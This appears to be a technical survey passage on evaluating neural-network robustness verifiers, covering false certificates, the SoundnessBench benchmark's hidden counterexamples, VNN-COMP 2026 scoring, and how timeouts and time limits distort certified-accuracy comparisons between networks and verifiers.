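The proofs behind V usually concern the real-valued network, while PGD attacks a floating-point version, so the two ends of a published range can describe different functions. If PGD breaks a verified image only by a tiny margin, the cause may be rounding rather than a bug in the verifier. An evaluator who wants to know about the deployed network should attack the deployed implementation.

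One remedy is to verify the program code, including its rounding, but software verifiers also make mistakes. The eight that Manino and colleagues tested on NeuroCodeBench 2.0 gave correct verdicts on 11% of tasks and wrong ones on 3%, on average, so roughly one in five of their definite answers was wrong. Szász and colleagues point to another option, fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding errors in certificates based on a limit on how fast a network's output can change.

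### Catching false certificates

The simplest check is to attack the verified inputs. If the attack finds a valid adversarial example for one of them, the certificate is false for the attacked network.

Comparing totals is a weaker test. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack on the same images, so if it does, there is an error, but errors can also go unnoticed when it doesn't. In the hypothetical example, PGD broke 80 images, leaving 77% accuracy under attack. If the verifier had falsely certified 20 of those 80, certified accuracy would be 62%, still well below 77%, so only an image-by-image comparison would find the false certificates.

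Comparing verifiers can also help, but two tools may share a fault. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, so a bug there can produce the same false proof in both.

None of these checks exposes a false certificate if every attack fails and every tool agrees. ACT, a 2026 competition entrant, has a check that does not need an adversarial example. It runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the values inside the network with the ranges the verifier computed. In the first section's example, z equals 2x₁, with x₁ between −1 and 1. If a faulty verifier computed a range of −1 to 1 for z, the sample x₁ = 1 would give z = 2 and expose the error, even if the network were robust. The check can miss a wrong range if none of the samples produces a value outside it.

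Some verifiers produce a proof that a separate program can check. According to Zhou and colleagues, this approach works only for particular verifiers and cannot test most others. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP.

### Hidden counterexamples

SoundnessBench tests verifiers on inputs that are known to be non-robust but that attacks fail to break. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks of nine designs on synthetic data. For each network they took 20 inputs, planted a counterexample near ten of them, and left the other ten as ordinary instances so that developers could not assume that every instance was falsifiable. The planting works as follows:

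1. Choose a random wrong class and a random perturbation that moves every coordinate by at least 98% of ε.
2. Train the network to give the planted input the wrong class. This part of the loss falls to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, because a larger lead would make the counterexample easier to find.
3. At the same time, train the network to classify correctly the perturbed inputs that PGD finds around all 20 inputs. Training on only the newest perturbations can undo what the network learned from earlier ones, so the method reuses those from the last 300 rounds.
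4. Attack the finished network with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and keep only the planted counterexamples that neither attack finds.

Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 passed. Both training techniques mattered in tests on four network settings. Training with the limit on the lead produced an average of 5.8 to 10 hidden counterexamples out of ten, compared with 0 to 1.2 without the limit. Training on only the newest perturbations produced none.

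On these 206 instances, accuracy under attack is 100% and true robust accuracy is 0%. Any proof of robustness is therefore false, and a verifier that times out on all 206 gets the correct certified accuracy of 0%. In VeriStress-GT, by contrast, every instance is robust and ρ is 1.

Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per instance. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT twice, once splitting the problem by neuron and once by input region.

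| Verifier | Instances it could process | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 | Two with average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 206 | 7 | Two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 | Two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 206 | 4 | Two with average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 | One with tanh, two vision transformers |
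| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 | None |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | None |

The average-pooling errors came from a bug in the shared library, which its developers have since fixed. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou did not support the vision transformers, so their counts of zero false proofs exclude the networks on which the 2023 version of Marabou produced 19 of its 29 false proofs.

The same bugs can make a verifier look stronger on the ordinary instances. On the average-pooling networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported proofs for 70% to 75% of them, while PyRAT and both versions of Marabou proved none. On the vision transformers, the 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs for 100%, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported none. No attack had broken any of these instances, so without the planted counterexamples, the unsound results would have looked like the best ones.

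A verifier can pass the benchmark and still be unsound. Zhou and colleagues added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and measured how severe each had to be before a false proof appeared. One bug made the verifier skip a random share of the subproblems in its search, and the benchmark exposed it only when that share reached 38% to 45%, depending on the network and the tool. Another bug shrank the allowed region and the ranges inside the network, and it went unnoticed until the reduction reached 26% to 50%. Any reduction above 2% leaves the planted counterexample outside the region that the verifier examines, but the verifier's bounds were probably still too loose to complete a false proof. The networks are also small, with at most 75 input numbers.

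### Checking counterexamples in VNN-COMP 2026

When tools disagree, VNN-COMP requires the tool that claims a violation to supply a counterexample, because one run of the network is enough to check it. If the counterexample is valid, the organisers treat the competing proofs as wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer is 15 times the points earned for a correct one.

Rounding complicates this check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small fixed amount, and Ladner and colleagues explain that this could make two contradictory answers both count as correct. Suppose x may be at most 1 and the margin of the correct class is 1.00005 − x. The margin is never below 0.00005, so a verifier can correctly prove the property. If the rules also allow an input error of 0.0001, another tool can submit x = 1.0001, where the margin is −0.00005. Both answers would then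 be accepted, although the counterexample lies slightly outside the original input range.

For 2026, the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs, so they would reject x = 1.0001. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes neural networks, and sorted the results into three groups:

- A counterexample is correct if the input is within the allowed region and the output violates the property exactly. Only these can show that another tool's proof is wrong.
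- It is "correct with tolerance" if the input is within the region but the output misses the violation by no more than 10⁻⁴. The tool receives full points, but the result does not count against a tool that claims a proof.
- Otherwise, it is incorrect.

Contradictory answers can still both earn points. In the example, a tool could submit x = 1, where the margin is 0.00005, less than 10⁻⁴ away from a violation. An evaluator computing robust accuracy could count such an input as unresolved unless a verifier has proved it robust. Fixing the software version makes the check repeatable, but ONNX Runtime also uses floating-point numbers, so another program could classify a borderline case differently.

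### Incorrect results by tool

Ladner and colleagues publish one count of incorrect results per tool for the competition's main track. The count includes answers with a missing counterexample, so it is not a count of false proofs. Of the 13 tools, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v had no incorrect results, and the other eight had at least one.

| Tool | Correct results | Incorrect, or counterexample missing | Where they occurred |
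|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three others |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |

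Agate's 955 penalties were probably mostly for missing or unusable counterexamples, and missing counterexamples do not raise certified accuracy. Agate received no credit for a counterexample on any benchmark. On ACAS Xu, at least 45 of its 46 penalties were on instances that other tools had falsified, while it correctly proved 85 of the 139 safe ones. A tool that produced false proofs at random would be unlikely to make such selective mistakes.

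At least two of ACT's three penalties on ACAS Xu were for invalid counterexamples. Other tools settled all 186 instances and found violations in 47. ACT correctly falsified 46 of those, so at most one penalty can be on an instance with a violation. The others must be on instances that other tools proved safe.

Some benchmarks exist partly to expose errors. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, and its designer knew the answer to each in advance. About 18% of the instances in a CIFAR-100 benchmark have known adversarial examples, and no tool received a penalty there. The 2025 competition added SoundnessBench, which had only falsifiable instances, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). In the 2026 version, five tools each proved 14 of the 60 instances. α,β-CROWN falsified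 another 45, so it can now find many of the planted counterexamples.

Elsewhere, a false proof is penalized only if some tool finds a counterexample. The 2026 competition reused the vision-transformer benchmark from 2023, and again no tool falsified any instance. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, proved 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the lack of penalties is not evidence of that.

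## Comparing trained networks

Researchers usually publish certified accuracy to show that one network or training method is better than another. The ranking depends on the difference between their certified accuracies, and the unresolved inputs for both networks make that difference uncertain.

### The range of a difference

Suppose a verifier has checked networks A and B on the same N images at the same radius. Write L_A and H_A for the lower and upper bounds on A's true robust accuracy, V/N and (V + U)/N, and L_B and H_B for those of B. The difference between the two true accuracies is largest if A is at the top of its range and B at the bottom, and smallest in the opposite case:

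L_A − H_B ≤ true difference ≤ H_A − L_B

The width of this range is the sum of the two unresolved shares. The four counts for each network cannot narrow it, because A's robustness on an image does not constrain B's.

Network A is certainly more robust on these images if L_A is greater than H_B. In terms of counts, this condition is

V_A − V_B > U_B

To guarantee that A has more robust images than B, A's lead in verified images must exceed the number of images that B left unresolved. A's own unresolved images do not matter, since any that turn out to be robust only extend its lead.

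The hypothetical network from earlier, with 600 of 1,000 images verified and 150 unresolved, has a range of 60% to 75%. A second network with 550 verified and 40 unresolved has a range of 55% to 59%. The first network's lead of 50 verified images is greater than the second's 40 unresolved images, so the first ranks higher, by 1 to 20 percentage points. If the second network had 100 unresolved images, its range would be 55% to 65%. The difference could then be from −5 to 20 points, so either network could rank higher.

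Under this condition, more computing time can help confirm a lead by finding new proofs for A, which raise V_A, or new counterexamples for B, which lower U_B. New proofs for B do not help, because they move images from U_B to V_B and leave V_B + U_B unchanged.

Published comparisons do not always use the same images or radius. In comparing training methods on CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues list a competitor's certified accuracy of 35.20% beside their own 20.27%. According to their footnotes, the competitor's figure comes from 500 images at a radius of 7.65/255 instead of 8/255. With 500 images, sampling error alone is about four percentage points either way at 95% confidence.

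### Robust, or easy to verify

A network can have a high certified accuracy because it is robust on many images or because a verifier can handle it easily. If R is the number of images on which the network is in fact robust, then

V/N = (R/N) · (V/R)

R/N is the true robust accuracy. V/R is the share of robust images that the verifier manages to prove.

Suppose one network is robust on 70% of images and the verifier proves 80% of those, so its certified accuracy is 56%. Another network is robust on only 60% of images, but the verifier proves 98% of those, so its certified accuracy is 58.8% and it ranks higher despite being less robust.

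R is unknown while some images are unresolved, so the two factors cannot be computed exactly. But R is at most V + U, so the verifier must have proved at least V/(V + U) of the robust images. If that share is near 100% for both networks, certified accuracy ranks them almost entirely by robustness.

### A network and its wider version

In the report on the 2026 verification competition, the ranking of one pair of networks depends on how the evaluator counts timeouts. For a benchmark of networks that are hard to verify, one of the organisers trained two architectures on each of three tasks: CNN-7 and Wide CNN-7, which has twice as many filters in every convolutional layer. α,β-CROWN then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. Ladner and colleagues publish the ordinary accuracy, certified accuracy and timeouts, and the last two columns below are calculated from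 these. All figures are percentages.

| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Resolved-only rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 70.69 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 70.36 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.97 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.06 | 35.92 |
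| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 28.48 | 30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 29.53 | 32.36 |

The calculation assumes that timeouts were the only unresolved results, since the published figures list no other kind. For the first network, certified and timed-out images make up 72.62% of the test set and misclassified images make up 16.46%, so under this assumption the verifier falsified the remaining 10.92%. If some of those were crashes or "unknown" answers, the upper bound would be higher than 72.62%.

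The next table gives CNN-7's lead over the wide network in percentage points. A negative number means that the wide network is ahead.

| Images and ε | Lead in certified accuracy | Lead in resolved-only rate | Lead in upper bound | Range of the true difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.76 | 0.33 | −1.99 | −8.57 to 12.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.43 to 2.23 |
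| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | −0.54 | −1.05 | −2.19 | −4.55 to 1.82 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CNN-7 leads clearly if timeouts count as failures, the two networks are nearly equal if timeouts are left out, and the wide network leads if timeouts count as possibly robust. The wide network has the higher upper bound mainly because it misclassifies fewer images, 1,463 compared with 1,646. The verifier falsified almost the same number for both networks, 1,076 and 1,092.

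The order depends on how many of the wide network's 1,433 timed-out images are robust:

- If at most 575 are, CNN-7 is more robust, whatever happens with its own 658 timeouts.
- If at least 1,235 are, the wide network is more robust, again regardless of CNN-7's timeouts.
- Between those numbers, the answer depends on both groups.

If the same share ρ of timed-out images is robust for both networks, the order changes at

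ρ = (6,604 − 6,028)/(1,433 − 658) = 74.3%

The resolved-only rate makes the networks look equal because it implicitly sets ρ to about 70% for each, close to the 74% crossover. Earlier sections found values of ρ well above and well below 74% on other networks, so those results do not settle the comparison.

The verifier proved at least 90.9% of the robust images for CNN-7 (6,604 out of 7,262) and at least 80.8% for the wide network (6,028 out of 7,461). Part or all of CNN-7's lead in certified accuracy could therefore come from being easier to verify.

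The other two pairs have the same leader in every column, so any shared value of ρ gives the same order. The rankings could still change, because ρ can differ between networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CNN-7 leads by 89 verified images and the wide network left 132 unresolved. If at least 90 of those 132 are robust and none of CNN-7's timed-out images are, the wide network is ahead. The order on TinyImageNet could reverse in the same way, since the wide network leads by 54 verified images and CNN-7 left 236 unresolved.

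### Networks trained to verify quickly

The verifier's speed can also change because of how a network is trained. Xiao and colleagues set out to train networks that are both robust and quick to verify. Their main tool is a penalty on undecided ReLUs. For a ReLU whose input lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + u · l)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. With bounds of 1 and 3, the ReLU is always active, and the penalty is −tanh(4), or nearly −1. With bounds of −1 and 2, the ReLU is undecided, and the penalty is −tanh(−1), or about 0.76. Minimising the penalty therefore tends to keep each ReLU on one side of its bend for every permitted perturbation. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, one setting of the penalty cut the number of undecided ReLUs to 16% of the original number, made verification 65 times faster, and lowered ordinary accuracy by one point.

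For each task, Xiao and colleagues trained one network with the penalty and a control network without it, then verified both with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The table converts their results, in percent, into a range for the penalised network's lead over the control. The upper bounds come from PGD.

| Images and ε | Certified, control | Certified, with penalty | Under PGD, control | Under PGD, with penalty | Range of the true difference |
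|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.58 | 94.33 | 95.12 | 95.13 | −0.79 to 3.55 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 86.45 | 89.79 | 93.14 | 93.14 | −3.35 to 6.69 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.99 | 80.68 | 91.64 | 92.05 | −10.96 to 14.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.53 | 45.93 | 51.58 | 49.92 | −5.65 to 4.39 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.09 | 20.27 | 31.28 | 26.78 | −11.01 to 19.69 |

Certified accuracy rose in all five settings, but the ranking remains uncertain in each. The verifier's counterexamples narrow the first range to between −0.12 and 2.80 points, so the penalised network can trail by at most 12 images in 10,000.

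The last row shows the largest effect. The penalty nearly tripled certified accuracy, while accuracy under attack fell by 4.5 points and ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. For the control network, the verifier had timed out on 26.37% of all images, almost four times the share it proved. Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to faster verification, which let the verifier finish many more proofs within the 120 seconds. The certified figures alone could easily lead a reader to conclude that the penalty had made the network more robust.

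Simpler changes had a similar effect on MNIST at ε = 0.1. For a network trained only on adversarial examples, the verifier proved 19 of the first 100 images robust with a limit of one hour per image, and took almost 50 minutes on average. Xiao and colleagues then added a penalty on the size of the weights and set near-zero weights to exactly zero. A network with fewer nonzero weights gives the verifier's solver fewer variables. Certified accuracy rose to 89.13% with a two-minute limit per image, and the average time fell to 12 seconds.

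Most of the later gains in certified accuracy for these MNIST networks came from fewer timeouts, as the earlier table shows. From the network with only the weight penalty to the one with every technique, certified accuracy rose by 12.16 points and timeouts fell by 13.76 points, while accuracy under PGD barely changed. The network with only the weight penalty may be more robust, because its upper bound on robust accuracy is higher than the other's true robust accuracy of about 94.4%.

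Network size also affects the comparison. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, the large penalised network described earlier did slightly better under PGD than the smaller one in the table above, but its certified accuracy, measured on only the first 1,000 images, was about 21 points lower.

### Whether verifiability deserves credit

One counterargument is that a ranking should reward networks that are easy to verify. An aircraft manufacturer that must show a regulator proofs for particular inputs is not helped by a network that is probably robust on them if current verifiers can't prove it. Xiao and colleagues argue for designing training and verification together for this reason. Discussing their benchmark, Ladner and colleagues similarly argue that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees with a reasonable amount of computing.

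The argument is sound for a buyer who needs certificates now. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalised network has 2,027 proofs and the control has 709. The penalised network also makes 1,024 more mistakes on unperturbed images, which the buyer has to weigh against the extra proofs.

The argument does not support the claim that a training method makes networks more robust. How easily a network can be verified also depends on the verifier, and verifiers improve over time. When a newer verifier proves more results for the hard-to-verify network, that network's certified accuracy rises without any change to the network, and a ranking based on ease of verification can reverse. If a training penalty lowered the other network's ordinary accuracy, a newer verifier does not recover the loss, because the penalty's effect is in the weights.

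Authors can keep the two claims apart by stating what they counted. V is enough to show that this verifier produced more certificates for one network than for another in 120 seconds. Claiming that one network is more robust requires its lower bound to exceed the other network's upper bound.

### Shorter time limits

If a ranking depends on the time limit, evaluators need to know how long the limit must be. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) studied this for networks trained with interval bounds in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Their main criticism is that researchers compare training methods using a single network from each, although every method can trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy. They compare the methods' Pareto fronts instead. A network is on a method's Pareto front if no other network from that method does at least as well on both measures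 and better on one.

The fronts come from an automatic search over the training settings of four methods: IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. Each method had 300 training runs per task. Fast incomplete verifiers estimated certified accuracy during the search, and α,β-CROWN then ran on the best networks with 1,000 seconds per image.

On CIFAR-10, repeating the final step with a limit of 100 seconds preserved the fronts. Total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for the MTL-IBP networks at ε = 2/255 and from 1,585 to 227 hours for the SABR networks. These are reductions of about six and seven times, although the paper describes the savings as more than tenfold. On TinyImageNet, preserving the fronts required a limit of 250 seconds, which roughly halved verification time.

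The appendix is more cautious than the main text. In the CIFAR-10 experiments reported there, a limit of 100 seconds recovered most of the networks on the fronts, and longer limits mainly shifted the fronts towards higher certified accuracy. A short limit can therefore be enough to choose between networks, even if it understates the certified accuracy of each. Kaulen and colleagues recommend short limits for finding good networks and long ones for the final figures in a paper.

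They also argue that the field should develop networks that take little compute to verify, instead of raising time limits to gain a few more proofs. Their evidence supports short limits mainly for comparisons between similar networks. The networks in the experiment on time limits shared one architecture, so a shorter limit probably reduced their numbers of proofs by similar amounts. In a separate experiment, Kaulen and colleagues compared five architectures with a limit of 300 seconds and warned that the reduced limit may favour smaller networks. In the competition benchmark, the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 had more than twice as many timeouts as CNN-7 even after 1,000 seconds. A shorter limit could increase its disadvantage.

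The rule for settled rankings also applies to the improvements that the search found over earlier results. In the CTBench benchmark of Mao and colleagues, the CROWN-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had 57.28% accuracy under attack. Kaulen and colleagues used the same method to train a network that α,β-CROWN certified on 60.94% of images. The new network is therefore more robust on the test set, even if all of the old one's unresolved images are robust. The new MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 64.54%, which is within the older one's range of 64.41% to 67.69%, so it may not be more robust, although its ordinary accuracy is a point higher.

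Part of each improvement comes from choosing training settings on the test images, which is common in this field. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate validation images for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, every front was worse. Tuning on the test set biases a comparison in favour of whichever method received more tuning, and this bias remains however timeouts are counted.

### Verifiers that suit one training method

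A loose incomplete verifier takes little compute, but it can be a problem when comparing networks from different training methods. *Cascading Robustness Verification* points out that such a verifier can underestimate the robustness of networks trained with another kind of bound.

The paper's example is an MNIST network trained with a semidefinite relaxation (SDP). The paper checks it with two verifiers, one based on linear programming and the other on a different SDP formulation from the one used in training. The SDP verifier alone certified 22% of images in 156 minutes. The linear verifier certified 14%. Running the linear verifier first and the SDP verifier only on the remaining images certified 36% in 72 minutes. The upper bound was 48%.

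In theory, the tighter SDP verifier should have proved everything that the linear one did. According to the paper, it often failed to converge, so some of its failures came from the computation and not from loose bounds. Since 14% and 22% add up to the combined 36%, the two verifiers apparently certified no image in common. If only the SDP verifier were used, this network would rank below any network certified on 23% of images, although the two verifiers together certify 36%.

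Xiao and colleagues describe an older case in which two research groups each developed a training method with its own certification step, and each step worked much less well on the network trained with the other group's method.

Such a mismatch reverses the ranking of two CTBench networks from the earlier table. With CROWN-IBP as the verifier, the network trained with CROWN-IBP scores more than 30 points higher than the one trained with MTL-IBP. The MTL-IBP network is actually more robust, because MN-BaB certifies more images for it than the CROWN-IBP network classifies correctly under attack.

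Kaulen and colleagues measured how well CROWN, which takes little compute, predicts the order of networks under α,β-CROWN when the networks come from the same method. For each Pareto front, they ranked the networks by the accuracy each verifier certified and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
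|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| SABR | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

At the larger radius on CIFAR-10, CROWN ranks the networks in almost the same order as the complete verifier. At the smaller radius, 2/255, its ranking of the ten MTL-IBP networks is only weakly related to the complete verifier's. Each correlation is computed from at most 13 networks, and the perfect correlation for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet is computed from two. The networks on a front are also similar in quality, so their order is harder to predict than that of a more varied selection.

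These results are consistent with the finding on time limits, because a complete verifier stopped after 100 seconds is still much stronger than CROWN alone. Shortening the time limit saved most of the computation and preserved the fronts. Replacing the complete verifier with a loose one saves more computation but can change how the networks rank.

### Differences between random seeds

The same training method produces a different network for each random seed, which fixes random choices such as the starting weights. So even a settled ranking of two networks does not show which training method is better.

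Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. They stopped each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for up to five minutes per image. At ε = 0.007, certified accuracy averaged 54.3% across the networks, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, compared with 0.057 points for ordinary accuracy.

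Le and Cao count the properties that the verifier proved within the time limit. A timeout scores the same as a counterexample, so the average and standard deviation don't separate differences in robustness from differences in ease of verification. If two seeds certified 80% and 30% of images, the second network could be 50 points less robust, or it could have timed out on most of the remaining images. Publishing U for each seed would distinguish these cases.

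They compare their standard deviation with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, which are between 2.04 and 9.85 points and come without confidence intervals. This casts less doubt on those gains than it seems to, because their own networks were not trained to be robust and the radius was in the narrow band where certified accuracy falls steeply. The average was 81.6% at ε = 0.006 and 22.3% at 0.008, so a small shift in where a network's accuracy drops can change its score at 0.007 by tens of points.

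Networks trained for certification vary much less between seeds. Kaulen and colleagues retrained their selected networks with three seeds each and found a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 points, so they treat smaller differences from earlier results as insignificant. In the competition benchmark, the 5.76-point gap in certified accuracy between the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 is far larger than that. The 0.54-point gap on TinyImageNet is about the size of the variation between seeds, and its timeouts add further uncertainty.

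## Comparing verifiers on the same networks

When two verifiers check the same network on the same images at the same radius, true robust accuracy is the same for both. If both tools are sound, a difference in V/N can only come from V/R, the share of the R robust images that each tool proved robust.

The main objection to scoring unresolved images as failures then no longer applies. A timeout may reveal little about a network, but it is a failure of the verifier, which produced no proof in the time allowed. Ranking the tools does not require guessing ρ. The comparison still requires equal computing budgets and correct proofs.

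### What V/N hides

The range of possible scores can be narrow. Suppose that in the hypothetical test set of 1,000 images, 150 are misclassified and 100 have known adversarial examples. Any tool can prove 550 of the other 750 within a second, so every tool scores between 55% and 75%. If tool A proves 50 of the remaining 200 and tool B proves 10, their certified accuracies are 60% and 56%, a gap of only four points even though A proved five times as many of the hard images.

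V/N is also unaffected by counterexamples. A tool that falsifies 100 images gets the same score as one that times out on the same images, although the first tool has lowered the upper bound by ten points.

One way to widen the scale is to leave out the images on which the network is known to fail:

V/(V + U) = V/(N − M − F)

This is the share of inputs without a known failure that each tool proved. It is 80% for tool A and 74.7% for tool B, and it is a lower bound on V/R.

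The ratio depends on how many adversarial examples the evaluator found before running the verifier. The table shows tool A's score after attacks of different strength, assuming A finds no counterexamples itself. A proves the same 600 images robust each time.

| Images broken by the preliminary attack | Images left for the verifier | V/(V + U) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 850 | 70.6% |
| 50 | 800 | 75.0% |
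| 100 | 750 | 80.0% |
| 130 | 720 | 83.3% |

If all tools are scored against the same list of known failures, the ratio has the same denominator for each and ranks them in the same order as V/N. The β-CROWN comparison described earlier uses one such list, because a single PGD attack sets the upper bound for every method. On CNN-B-Adv, β-CROWN verified 72% of the images without a known failure, and PRIMA verified 58%.

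The ranking of tools can change if each tool's denominator leaves out only the instances that tool falsified. Ladner and colleagues list 200 instances on TinyImageNet networks in the 2026 competition. NNV proved 80 and falsified 10, while PyRAT proved 75 and falsified 35. V/(V + U), with each tool's own falsified instances left out, is 42.1% for NNV and 45.5% for PyRAT, so the tool with fewer proofs ranks higher. Leaving out the 39 instances that a third tool, Vibecheck, falsified gives 49.7% for NNV and 46.6% for PyRAT.

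### Points for proofs and counterexamples

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for each correct result, whether a proof or a counterexample, and 0 for an unresolved instance, and it deducts 150 for a wrong result. Tools earn no extra points for finishing before the time limit. The organisers also measure how long each tool takes to start, from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, and adjust the limits to compensate. Otherwise, the slowest tool to start would lose more than half its time on a benchmark with a 20-second limit.

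Tools can rank differently by instances solved than by instances proved. In the main track, PyRAT solved more instances than NeuralSAT (2,679 to 2,637) but proved fewer (1,586 to 1,639). On a CIFAR-100 benchmark, SuperSimple falsified 33 instances, as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but proved none, so its solved share of 16.5% came entirely from its attack.

The penalty determines when a tool should answer instead of returning "unknown". If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

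10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150

The expected score from guessing is positive only if p, the probability that the guess is correct, is above 150/160, or 93.75%. In a plain count of reported proofs, which has no penalty for wrong answers, guessing would always raise the score.

In practice the threshold is lower for guessing that a property holds, because the organisers usually penalise a false proof only if another tool falsifies the instance. Suppose half of a tool's unresolved instances are non-robust, but other tools falsify only one in ten of those. If the tool claimed a proof on every unresolved instance, it would be wrong on half of them but penalised on only 5%, and would gain an average of 2 points per instance. Such guessing is riskier on benchmarks with known answers.

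For the final ranking, the organisers score each tool on each benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points, counting negative totals as zero, and add up these scores. On safeNLP, a set of 1,080 questions about text classifiers, NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for 963 correct results and lost 12,900 for 86 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, so it scored zero.

If NeuralSAT had returned "unknown" on those 86, it would have scored 89.2 on safeNLP. That would have raised its overall total from 1,725.5 to 1,814.7, just ahead of PyRAT's 1,813.6, and moved it from fourth place to third.

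Dividing by the best tool's points also hides the instances that tool left unresolved. On the benchmark built from hard-to-verify networks, α,β-CROWN scored 100, although it solved only 38 of the 60 instances.

### Run times and unsolved instances

Papers often compare average run times as well. A run that times out has no finishing time, so the evaluator has to decide what time to record for it, and this choice can reverse which verifier appears faster.

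Suppose two tools attempt ten instances with a 600-second limit. Tool A solves eight of them in 20 seconds each and the other two in 500 seconds each. Tool B solves the same eight in 10 seconds each and stops without solving the other two.

| Averaging rule | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Each tool's own solved instances | 116 s | 10 s |
| Instances that both tools solved | 20 s | 10 s |
| All ten, with 600 s entered for each unsolved instance | 116 s | 128 s |

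Under the first rule, A's two extra solutions worsen its average because they are slow. The second rule discards those two instances, so A gains nothing from solving them. Under both rules, B could improve its average by giving up on more of its slowest instances. The last rule removes that advantage, provided the evaluator records the full 600 seconds even when B stops after five seconds.

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) use this last rule in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*. They ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from earlier papers, with 100 images per network and a limit of 3,600 seconds per query. They count every unsolved query as 3,600 seconds, with no further penalty, and treat a query as solved if the verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample. The averages include only queries that at least one of the compared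 tools solved. Leaving out the rest does not change the order of the tools, because each omitted query would add 3,600 seconds to every tool's total.

The table shows the five tools that run on CPUs, tested on 25 MNIST ReLU networks at ε = 0.012. The last column shows what the first rule in the example would give, calculated from the published averages. The counts of instances that only one tool solved come from the version of the study in König (2025), *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*.

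| Verifier | Solved, of 2,500 | Solved by no other tool in the table | Average with 3,600 s for unsolved | Average over own solved instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 263 s | about 52 s |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 389 s | about 98 s |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 1,801 s | about 162 s |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 1,964 s | about 7 s |
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 3,241 s | about 1,680 s |

Neurify looks seven times faster than VeriNet when its time is averaged over only the instances it solved, but it solved fewer than half as many. Most of its failures occurred because it accepts images only in certain array formats, and many of the networks used a different one. Recording 3,600 seconds for those queries helps measure how useful the program is in practice on this collection, but not how well its method would work with a better input routine.

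Keeping only the instances that every tool solved would have made this comparison useless. The five tools had only 42 solved queries in common out of 2,500 on MNIST, and none on CIFAR-10. The three tools that use graphics processors had 1,048 in common on CIFAR-10, but they solved all of these by finding counterexamples, so a table restricted to them would contain no proofs.

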